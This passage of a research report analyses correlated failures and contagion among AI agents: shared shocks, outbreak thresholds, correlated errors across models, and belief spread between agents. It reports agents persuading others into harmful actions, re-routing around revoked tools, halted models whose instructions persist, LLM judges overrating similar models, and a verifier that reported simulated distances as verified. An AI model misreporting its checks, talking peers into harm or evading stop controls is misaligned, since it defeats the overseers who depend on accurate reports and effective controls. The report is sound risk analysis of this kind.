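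To have a reasonable chance of telling a 10% failure rate from a 1% rate, a researcher needs about 100 runs in each group. If mass failures happen once in 10,000 runs, waiting for them is impractical, and the researcher has to plant the first failure, as Wu and colleagues did. This measures how far a failure spreads, but not how often a shared flaw would have made the agents fail without influencing each other.

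## Can one model describe both kinds of failure in a population of AI agents?

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, describe both common-cause failure and contagion in one mathematical framework, though it needs different quantities for each. Several of the assumptions the framework takes from engineering and finance don't hold for agents. All the numbers are illustrative and none were estimated from real agents, so the results show what could happen but not how likely it is. Both economists work for the US Federal Reserve, but they wrote in their own names and call the paper preliminary.

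### A shock that hits every agent

In the simplest version, each agent's loss on a given day is its own random error plus a shock that hits every agent at once. In a large population the individual errors average out, but the shock adds the same amount to the average loss whether there are ten agents or 10,000.

Nagaraj and Lee measure the danger by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5% of days. Suppose a shock occurs on 1% of days and costs each agent 1, and leave individual errors aside. Over 1,000 days, the worst 5% are 50 days. About ten of those have a shock and a loss of 1, and the other 40 have no loss, so the expected shortfall is 10/50, or 0.20. The average loss over all 1,000 days is only 0.01. For a large population, the general formula is

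expected shortfall = (size of shock × probability of shock) / share of days counted + average individual error

provided that the shock is no more frequent than the share of days counted. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula, so adding agents can't push the expected shortfall below this floor. The table compares the shared shock with agents that each fail independently on 1% of days.

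| Agents | Expected shortfall, shared shock | Expected shortfall, independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The floor resembles the beta-factor limit on redundant pumps, where a third or fourth pump barely reduces the chance that all of them fail.

Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any single model, but expected shortfall can fail to show the benefit. Suppose half the agents switch to a second model, which has its own independent shock on 1% of days. Shocks are now about twice as frequent, but each makes half as many agents fail. The worst 5% of days still include all the shocks, so the expected shortfall stays at 0.20, even though the chance that every agent fails on the same day has dropped from 1% to 0.01%. The average over only the worst 1% of days does show the improvement, falling from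 1 to about 0.5. A regulator assessing whether a second model has helped should therefore calculate expected shortfall at more than one cut-off.

### The outbreak threshold

For contagion, Nagaraj and Lee connect the agents at random. Each agent has c links on average, and a failure crosses any given link with probability q. The branching ratio is β = cq, which has nothing to do with the beta factor. If β is below 1, one seed failure affects only a few agents, however large the population. If β is above 1, the failure can reach a share S of the population, where S solves

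S = 1 − e^(−βS)

The equation comes from an agent's chance of escaping failure. If a share S of the population fails, an agent receives the failure βS times on average. When transmissions are independent, its chance of receiving none is e^(−βS), which must equal the share of agents that escape, 1 − S.

With four links per agent and q at 0.5, β is 2. Starting from S = 1 and putting each answer back into the equation gives 0.86, 0.82 and 0.81, before settling at about 0.80. With q at 0.2, β is 0.8 and the only solution is S = 0. A seed failure then affects five agents on average, including the first, whether the population has 10,000 members or a million.

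Even above the threshold, some seeds die out early. In this model, S is also the chance that a seed starts a large outbreak, so about one seed in five dies out early when β is 2. Small changes matter most near the threshold. Raising q from 0.25 to 0.3 in the same network raises β from 1 to 1.2, and the largest possible outbreak grows from a negligible share of the population to 31%.

### When a shared flaw starts the outbreak

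A shared flaw can also supply the seeds. If it makes a share g of the agents fail directly, and those failures then spread, the total share that fails, G, solves

G = 1 − (1 − g)e^(−βG)

Nagaraj and Lee use this equation for the narrower case where one agent talks another into a state in which a shock would make it cause harm. The same mathematics applies when the failures themselves spread.

| Agents that fail directly | Total if nothing spreads | Total if β = 0.8 | Total if β = 2 |
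|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 28% | 83% |
| 5% | 5% | 17% | 81% |
| 1% | 1% | 4.5% | 80% |

Halving the number of agents with the flaw prevents much of the damage below the threshold but almost none above it, unless the replacement model is also less likely to pick up other agents' failures.

The equation describes both companies with 100 invoice agents. In world A, g is 100% on bad days and β is zero. In world B, g is 1%, because one agent fails by itself, and β is high enough for the failure to spread to all the others.

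### How often outbreaks start and how long they last

The equations so far leave out time. Nagaraj and Lee also develop a continuous-time version, in which contagion is a self-exciting process like the one statisticians fit to corporate defaults. The epidemic model that Wu and colleagues published with their experiments treats the frequency of seeds and the speed of recovery as separate quantities.

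If each decision has a probability s of producing a seed failure, the chance of at least one seed in M independent decisions is 1 − (1 − s)^M. If s is one in a million and 1,000 agents each make 1,000 decisions per day, at least one seed appears on 63% of days. However, a test of 10,000 decisions would probably find none.

The branching ratio in this model is the product of three quantities: how often an affected agent passes work to others, how long it stays affected, and the probability that a recipient adopts the bad part (the adoption probability). Suppose an affected agent passes work to two agents an hour, and each has a 15% chance of acting on the bad part. If the agent stays affected for five hours, the ratio is 2 × 5 × 0.15 = 1.5. If it recovers in half that time, either by correcting itself or because an operator resets it, the ratio is 0.75 and large outbreaks stop. Making seeds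 rarer would leave the ratio at 1.5, so outbreaks would be less frequent but just as large.

Recovery also changes the course of an outbreak. The equation for S assumes that each agent fails at most once, but an agent that an operator has reset can read the same bad file again. If recovered agents are as receptive as before and mix freely, a failure with a ratio of 2 persists, settling at a level where half of the agents are affected at any moment. An operator who resets agents one at a time could have to keep doing so indefinitely, whereas resetting all of them together and deleting the file would end the failure.

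For a population with several models, Wu and colleagues use a separate ratio for each pair of models. Suppose each agent contacts two agents on its own model and two on another, and the adoption probability is 0.5 within a model and 0.1 between models. Each failure causes 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2 others, compared with 2 if everyone used the same model. Adding the second model makes the outbreak smaller but doesn't prevent it. Wu and colleagues' experiments didn't measure contact rates or recovery times, so they can't show whether any real population is above the threshold.

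### Common risk without a common model

So far, agents have only passed failures on. Nagaraj and Lee also let each agent respond to how the rest of the population is doing. An agent's loss is then its own error, plus any shared shock, plus a fraction λ of the other agents' average loss. Because every agent responds to the others, the population's average loss is multiplied by 1/(1 − λ). When λ is 0.5, the average loss doubles, so the floor of 0.20 in the first example becomes 0.40.

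If λ is constant and there is no shared shock, the response creates no new common risk in a large population. Losses are higher, but the individual errors still average out, so bad days are hardly worse than ordinary ones. Common risk appears when λ changes from day to day.

In Nagaraj and Lee's example, the agents share no model, prompt or tool, and their own errors cause an average loss of 0.15. Deference between agents, measured by λ, raises the average loss to 0.15/(1 − λ). On normal days λ is 0.1 and the average loss is 0.167. On the 3% of days when conditions are stressful, agents defer to each other more, so λ rises to 0.6 and the average loss rises to 0.375. The worst 5% of days consist of those stressful days and enough normal days to make up the other 2%, so the average loss across them, called the expected shortfall, is 0.292. The average loss over all days is 0.173, and the gap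 between these two figures doesn't close as the population grows.

The theorem requires all the agents to face the same stress at the same time and to become more deferential in response. Their own errors must also have a positive average and be independent of one another and of the stress. Under these conditions, the stress is a common cause, and the habit of deferring under it is the coupling factor. The result is therefore better read as a warning that agents running on different models can still share an important trait.

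Replacing models wouldn't remove this risk. Nagaraj and Lee instead propose dividing the agents into groups that respond only to their own members and face independent stress. The gap between expected shortfall and average loss shrinks slowly as the number of groups grows, from 0.119 with one group to 0.023 with 16 and 0.011 with 64. Dividing the agents wouldn't help in a market panic that reached every group at once.

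Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in deference a conjecture. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, had language models repeat a classic experiment on herding among investors. According to Nagaraj and Lee's summary, the models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for finance professionals. Hansen and Lee could induce the models to herd, so λ depends partly on the instructions. They didn't test whether λ rises under stress.

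*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) comes closer to a test. Nine models each made a decision after receiving one clue of their own and the opinions of up to three advisers. The study estimated how much weight the models gave each source, where 1 is the statistically correct weight. When clues and advisers were right 55% of the time, the models gave more weight to each adviser (about 1.55) than to their own clue (0.81). When both were right 70% of the time, the weights were 0.71 for each adviser and 0.85 for the clue.

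This only partly supports the conjecture. The weaker evidence always came in a legal task and the stronger in an investment task, so the subject matter changed along with the reliability. Overweighting a weak signal can also move a decision less than underweighting a strong one. With these weights, one adviser shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.4 in the legal task and 1.8 in the investment task.

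### Exploits and persuasion

A failure can spread through a technical weakness, such as a stolen password that opens another agent's account. It can also spread by persuasion, when one agent asks another to do something harmful and the second agent does it with its own legitimate permissions. Suppose each agent can send text to c′ others, and p is the adoption probability. Nagaraj and Lee show that the two routes add up:

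β = cq + c′p

If each agent has four technical links and q is 0.2, the first term is 0.8. If each agent can also write to 40 agents, and 1% of them would comply, the second term is 0.4. Neither route could sustain a large outbreak alone, but together they give a β of 1.2, and an outbreak can reach 31% of the population. A security team that checked only passwords and network access would measure 0.8 and wrongly conclude that the population was safe.

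The sum is correct only if both networks are random and independent of each other, each transmission is independent of the rest, and an agent affected by either route can spread the failure by both. If an agent that has been talked into something can only spread it by talking to others, the larger of the two terms determines whether there is a large outbreak. In the example the larger term is 0.8, so there is none. Nagaraj and Lee think the sum is usually right for agents that share a workspace, because the harmful action is often to write a file that other agents read. They are less sure that the networks are independent, since agents that share tools are often the ones that talk to each other.

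### Links that agents can change

Nagaraj and Lee checked their formulas against simulations, and most results agreed to within about 1%. The simulations used the same assumptions as the formulas, so the agreement confirms the algebra but not the assumptions.

One assumption is that the network stays fixed, but an agent, unlike a power line, can create new links by finding another place to leave messages. Cutting a link may therefore not stop a failure from spreading. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that when an agent loses access to one tool, its program may try again, pick another tool or send the task through a different channel. The links also don't have to exist at the same time, because a file that one agent writes today can mislead another next week.

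The number of links per agent may also grow with the population. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes StockAgent, a simulated market in which every agent's forum posts go into every other agent's prompt the next day. If each reader has a 1% chance of acting on a bad post, β is about 0.5 with 50 agents and 2 with 200. A company that tested this system with 50 agents would see every outbreak die out, then cross the threshold as it added customers. It would have to measure the links per agent from traffic in the full system, and measure them again whenever the system grows.

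### Transmissions that succeed or fail together

The assumption that transmissions are independent probably causes the largest errors. In the network with four links per agent and a q of 0.2, β is 0.8 and large outbreaks should be impossible. If all the agents run the same model, and one bad message in five works on every copy while the other four work on none, the average q is still 0.2. But a message that works crosses every link, so β is 4 for that message and the outbreak can reach 98% of the population. About a fifth of all seeds would therefore start a large outbreak.

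Eckhardt and Lee found the same problem in redundant software, where the average failure rate does not reveal that most programs fail on a few particular inputs. An operator needs to know both the average adoption and how much adoption varies from message to message. The correlation between real models' errors indicates how far they share such weaknesses.

Transmissions to one agent aren't independent either. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed models a wrong answer that several peers supported. Models switched to the wrong answer 16.7% of the time when the peers belonged to their own group. This rate rose to 21.4% when a member of another group then gave the correct answer. That increase would be unlikely if each wrong answer had its own fixed chance of persuading the model. Most of the effects of group membership disappeared when the models reasoned before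 answering, so q also depends on how an operator runs the model.

Some agents spread the infection much more than others. In simulations from *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), agents infected early passed the infection to one or two others on average, but one agent passed it to 19. This unevenness makes a short test misleading. If one agent in ten infects 20 others and the rest infect nobody, the average is 2, but nine in ten initial infections go no further. An operator could see several initial infections die out without learning that the population was above the threshold.

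### Many starting points

The outbreak equation assumes a single seed, and segmentation looks most effective under that assumption. At a β of 2, dividing the population into four equal groups limits the damage from one seed to 20% of all agents. If a shared flaw or an attacker starts a failure in each group, the total can still reach 80%.

Seeds among agents are likely to come in clusters. Wu and colleagues note that shared prompts and common model versions can make several agents fail at once, so they treat their formula for independent seeds only as a baseline. Suppose the same 1,000 agents still average one seed a day, but all the seeds come from bad updates, each of which causes 100 seeds on one day in a hundred. The company sees nothing wrong on 99% of days. On the remaining day, walls between groups are unlikely to help because most groups will contain a seed. Installing each update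 in one group first would mean that failures again start in only one place.

### Agents that react

Most models of contagion treat the parts as passive, meaning that they don't react to news of other failures. That is true of pumps, but depositors may withdraw their money because they hear that other banks are failing.

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated a bank with 15 AI depositors. In each of 12 rounds, the agents decided whether to withdraw. They couldn't communicate and saw only their own position and the bank's finances from the round before. If the bank ran out of cash, it had to sell assets at a discount, which left less for everyone else. The bank could have survived if the depositors had stayed, but it failed in 77% of runs across seven models.

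The contagion in these runs passed through the bank's balance sheet, which makes it shared-environment coupling. Neither β nor a seed failure describes it well, because no agent messaged another, so there were no links to count, and each withdrawal was a reasonable way to protect the agent's own money. A model of it needs to track the bank's cash and how agents respond as that cash shrinks, much as models of fire sales track a price. Since all 15 depositors in a run used the same AI model, some may also have withdrawn because of a shared tendency rather than in reaction to others. The failure rate alone is not enough to distinguish those withdrawals from ones caused by contagion.

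Reactions can also stop a failure. When the depositors could form coalitions whose members promised to leave their money in, the bank failed in only 26% of runs. Cutting all contact between agents can therefore remove a way to prevent a collapse, although the simulation enforced the promises and agents might not keep them voluntarily.

### Harm that comes too late to detect

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that detection can't lower the floor for irreversible harm. This follows directly from their assumption that detection acts only after the harm. In their model, the floor can be lowered only by removing the dangerous ability or reducing the share of agents exposed to the shared shock. When agents can persuade each other, limiting who may write to whom can also lower it.

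The assumption is reasonable for a shock that makes every agent delete its database at the same moment. In a cascade, however, the agents act one after another. If 100 agents would each delete a database over a day, an operator who notices the first deletion and stops the rest loses one database instead of 100. The value of detection therefore depends on whether the failure is a fast common-cause failure or a slower contagion, and the formula for the floor doesn't include that distinction.

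Stopping the rest may be hard. *The Law of Stop* warns that halting a model doesn't necessarily halt the instructions it has already issued. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) adds that a checkpoint works only if every relevant action passes through it, and that removing whatever gave agents an ability doesn't always remove the ability. Deleting the message that started an outbreak won't end it if agents have already copied the message into their own files and plans.

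## Do AI agents built on the same or similar models make the same mistakes?

Agents built on the same or similar models often make the same mistakes, and models from different companies share many mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models, mostly using answers from two public leaderboards. On HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. When two models were both wrong there, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

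How often two models matched depended on their developer, base architecture and accuracy. On Hugging Face, two models from the same developer matched 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same base architecture matched 7.6 points more often. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered much more there. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched 13.5 points more often than two average ones.

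A company also can't rely on brand names to tell which models are different. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

### When one model checks another

Companies often use one language model to judge another's work, and a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is checking will mark that mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on AI monocultures, warns that operators can easily mistake such agreement for corroboration.

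Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the effect with an index of similarity. Simple agreement is misleading because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. If two unrelated models are each right 90% of the time, both will be right or both wrong on 82% of questions. The index therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

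similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those two models agreed on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model was.

Nine judges then marked written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Even after allowing for accuracy, every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to it. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for a Llama model from Meta. The Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

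Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with models of similar ability from other developers, and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that the trend isn't simply due to better models failing only on the hardest questions.

Choosing a checker from a different family of models may help less than it seems. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

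P(both accept it) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used this formula to study 15 models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families.

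Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time if the correlation between their errors is 0.36, and 8.2% of the time if it is 0.26. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each model's error rate to 15% would lower the figure to 6.8%. In the actual data, pairing models from different families made even less difference than the lower correlation does in this example. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs, and mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs on another type of probe.

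Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They asked each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

### Agents that write software

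Multiple-choice questions are an imperfect measure of whether agents make the same mistakes, because agents can test and correct their work. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) therefore repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with AI agents instead of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

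A majority vote of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a threefold improvement, compared with about 19-fold for the students' programs. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844, or about two-thirds, had no observed failures. The rest failed on an average of about 416 inputs, slightly more than the average for a single program, presumably because two of their three programs had the same bug.

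The software around the model may not add much variety either. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 coding agents on the same 500 software tasks. The agents used eight frameworks, the programs that run a model in a loop and give it tools. As the models improved, the differences between frameworks shrank and the agents behaved more alike.

### How many independent agents is a group worth?

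Suppose a company averages the estimates of n agents. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/n + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. Since the average of m independent agents would have a variance of σ²/m, the n correlated agents are worth

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 100 agents with a correlation of 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about 3.3.

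| Agents | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.3 | Worth at ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Any number, at most | 10 | 3.3 | 1.4 |

A correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 between the errors of different models is realistic. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The majority was right 72% of the time, whereas a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

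The best single judge matched the panel on this test and beat it on two others, though a company would need some graded examples to know which judge was best. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings, because Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people. But question difficulty, measured by how much those people disagreed, explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall.

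Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models the same 64 trading situations and measured the part of each decision that the gap between price and value didn't explain. Averaging more models could never reduce the variance of this unexplained part below about half that of a single model. Pairs of more capable models were again more correlated. Sharing a provider had no significant effect, but with only 21 pairs, the study could easily have missed a modest one.

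Correlations from different studies aren't always comparable. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), forecasting agents on the same model had an error correlation of about 0.68. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The two studies measured error differently, so the higher figures don't show that three companies' models are more alike than copies of one model. The first study scored each answer as right or wrong, while the second measured the distance between the forecast probability and the outcome. If an event with a 90% chance doesn't happen, even forecasters who correctly gave it 90% all miss by 0.9, so part of the second correlation comes from chance in the outcomes rather than similarity between the models.

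### Why correlation doesn't predict the worst day

The effective number isn't enough to calculate how often every agent fails at once, because it only describes the variance of an average. For example, two companies might each have 100 agents. At the first, a shared fault disables all 100 on 0.3% of days, and on other days each agent independently has a 0.7% chance of failing. At the second, about 3.3% of days are difficult. Each agent independently has a 31% chance of failing on a difficult day and never fails on other days.

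At both companies, each agent fails on about 1% of days, the correlation is 0.3, and the 100 agents are equivalent to 3.3 independent ones. But at the first company all the agents fail together about once a year, while at the second about 31 fail on a difficult day and all 100 will practically never fail at once. Someone who treated the agents as 3.3 independent ones would expect total failure on one day in several million, which is wrong for both companies.

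Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often a whole group fails together. The study tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation predicted 2.1%, and fitting every pair separately raised the prediction only to 2.3%.

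Seventeen problems is a small sample, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. Still, no method of choosing among the 67 models' answers could have scored more than 94.8% on this test. An operator who wants to know the risk of every model failing at once has to count the cases where that happens, or deliberately look for inputs that cause it.

### When a better algorithm leaves everyone worse off

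*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even if it never malfunctions and is more accurate than what it replaces.

Suppose two firms want to hire the one outstanding applicant in a large pool. Each firm's own recruiters have an independent 50% chance of spotting that person. An algorithm has a 70% chance, but if it misses the applicant, it misses them for every firm that uses it. The firms choose in random order. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

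| | Other firm uses recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 35% chance, down from 37.5% when both used recruiters. With separate recruiters, an applicant overlooked at one firm might still be noticed at the other, but a shared algorithm removes that second look. Neither firm can fix this on its own, because if it alone went back to recruiters, its chance would drop to 32.5%.

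The loss in this example is small, and it may often be small in reality. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in one model of a hiring market and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market. It does not establish how large the loss could be in other models.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market using language models' ratings of real résumés. Employers did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model and best when they used the latest model from each of several companies. The latest models were more correlated than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. Applicants who got jobs were happiest when every employer used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. When employers instead interviewed their top quarter of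 applicants, about 20% of people got no interview even with 20 employers each using a different model, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random.

### The case for sharing a model

A fault that agents share is easier to repair than separate faults in different models, and a company that runs several models has to keep track of each one's faults. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Anthropic later resolved them. The bugs were in Anthropic's own systems, so its customers didn't have to find and install fixes themselves.

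Variety among models can also reduce accuracy. Suppose a model accepts 10% of false claims, and a company wants a second check. The table applies Gorbett and colleagues' formula to three options.

| Second check | Its error rate | Correlation | Both accept a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another run of the same model | 10% | 0.68 | 7.1% |
| A different, equally good model | 10% | 0.3 | 3.7% |
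| A different, weaker model | 30% | 0.3 | 7.1% |

The weaker model's extra mistakes cancel the whole benefit of using a different model. Chen likewise found that a varied group beat repeated runs of one model when the models were of similar quality, but that combining models rarely beat the single best one unless there was a good way to tell which model to trust on each question.

Repeated runs of one model don't always make the same mistakes. In the prediction-market study, the correlation between runs ranged from 0.59 to 0.83 depending on the model. That leaves some room for one run to catch another's mistake, but not much. Ten runs were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone.

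### Shared causes outside the model

Agents on completely different models can still fail together if they share something else.

| What the agents share | Possible fault | When a second model helps |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | An ambiguous sentence | If it interprets the sentence correctly |
| Data | A wrong exchange rate | If it notices the error |
| Tools | A faulty calculator | If it checks the result another way |
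| Provider or data centre | An outage | If it runs somewhere else |

Ron and colleagues traced many of their coding agents' shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification that every agent had received. When Ross and colleagues gave all the agents in a simulated market the same false commentary, the agents' trading errors no longer cancelled out.

Model providers can fail at the same time too. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had outages that began within about 80 minutes of one another. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that having all three services down at once is unusual. Claude's errors began at about 13:23 UTC and Grok's at 13:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. ChatGPT's problems began at about 14:43, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms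 hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

The companies gave different explanations. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and Anthropic blamed an unspecified "infrastructure issue". SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. It also apologised to other companies that use its computers, as Bell (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*.

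If another provider's models were running in Memphis, the outage there was a common cause. The failures could also have spread, because customers who lose one service may switch to another and overload it, much as power moves to the remaining lines when one trips. ChatGPT failed last, which is consistent with overload, but a routing error can happen without extra traffic. Coincidence is also possible. Xinhua found no public confirmation of a common cause, and CircleID notes that Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare had reported no major incidents at the time.

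A company that kept Claude as a backup for Grok could use neither that morning, whatever the cause. But the cause matters for choosing the next backup. If it was the Memphis centre, the company needs a provider that doesn't use that centre, and the public status pages didn't show which providers those were.

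## How readily does a failure pass from one AI agent to another?

In experiments, the chance that an agent acts on another agent's failure has ranged from almost zero to almost one. The chance depends on what the first agent passes on, how many others repeat it, and whether the recipient can get the same information elsewhere. Mistakes, beliefs and unsafe plans spread differently, and researchers have mostly studied them separately.

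### Mistakes in a team's messages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, such as shopping online, fixing software and doing office work. In most runs, they deliberately dropped, delayed or altered a message between two agents.

They compared three kinds of team. In a sequential team, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its findings to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision. A flat team is the same, except that the worker also sends its findings straight to the deciding agent. In a hierarchical team, a supervisor assigns the work and checks the results itself. When a message went wrong, flat teams still completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

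Most of this gap comes from the flat team's spare route, which the injected faults did not affect. When the worker's findings were lost on the way to the verifier, flat teams succeeded 66.5 percentage points more often than sequential ones. When the fault came before the worker had any findings to send, the difference was less than one point. In a follow-up with 18 runs per condition, every flat team succeeded when the fault hit one route and failed when it hit both. Like a pair of redundant pumps, the two routes can be defeated by a shared cause.

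The 3% figures also overstate how often a damaged message leads to a wrong answer. For some tasks, Zhou and colleagues counted a run as successful only if the right evidence had reached the agents that needed it. In one run, a message arrived without three required pieces of evidence and the verifier accepted it anyway. The agents' answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure.

An incomplete or altered message is more dangerous than a lost one because the next agent may accept it and carry on, whereas a lost message usually stops the team in an obvious way. Of the failures caused by incomplete messages, 76.2% gave no immediate sign of a problem, compared with 26.3% for altered messages and none for lost findings. The spare route in flat teams barely reduced these silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat ones.

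Switching the team to the flat arrangement rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while switching to a different model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5%.

Agents also make errors that researchers did not introduce. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The error that led to the failure typically appeared about a fifth of the way through the run. In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the team failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those. One verifier noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

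An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The team typically changed its next step but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

Agent teams do sometimes recover from mistakes, but Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so a team that fixed its mistake and finished the task would not be in the sample. In 11 of the failed runs, human reviewers had blamed an earlier step than Wang and colleagues did, and in most of these the team had corrected that earlier mistake before a different one caused the failure. The study also relied on an AI model to read the records, and no one has yet checked how often people would agree with it.

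In ten of the runs, the trouble started when a manager agent gave its group a garbled or different task. Whether this was contagion or a common cause depends on whether the manager counts as part of the population.

### Beliefs that need several supporters

An agent may ignore a claim from one peer but accept it from five. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured this by asking a small language model whether it accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston. The prompt stated how many of the agent's ten peers had already accepted the forecast.

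The probability that the model accepted a forecast rose along an S-shaped curve as more peers supported it. A plausible forecast reached even odds of acceptance with about three supporters when the prompt described the peers as experts, and with more than nine when it described them as unreliable. A second small model reached even odds with about two supporters for a plausible forecast, five for a borderline one and ten for an implausible one.

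When the curve is S-shaped, an operator who tests for contagion by planting one false belief can miss the risk. Suppose every agent has ten neighbours and accepts a claim 1% of the time if one of them believes it, but 90% of the time if five do. A single believer persuades only 0.1 others on average, so the planted belief will almost always die out. If half of each agent's neighbours hold the same belief at the start, nearly the whole population adopts it. The outbreak threshold described earlier would not predict this, because it treats each link as a separate chance of infection.

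The shape of the network also affects how far a belief spreads. In a clustered network, an agent's neighbours are often neighbours of each other, so a few early believers can all reach the same undecided agent. Links to distant agents carry a belief further but usually supply only one supporter at a time. Banerjee and Moghaddas simulated networks of 30 agents using claims near the threshold between spreading and dying out. The belief reached 67% of agents on clustered networks and 43% on random ones with the same number of links. With the second model, it reached 83% and 65%.

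Segmentation keeps a belief from spreading between groups, but if it also links the agents within each group more tightly, the belief may therefore need fewer early supporters to take over one group.

Banerjee and Moghaddas also tested whether a consensus would outlast the pressure that created it. They gradually added agents that would never give up a particular belief, continued until all the other agents had adopted it, and then withdrew the added agents. The others kept the belief even after all the pressure had gone, so in this experiment a false belief was easier to prevent than to remove. The gap between the pressure needed to establish a belief and the pressure needed to maintain it was widest for the least plausible claims.

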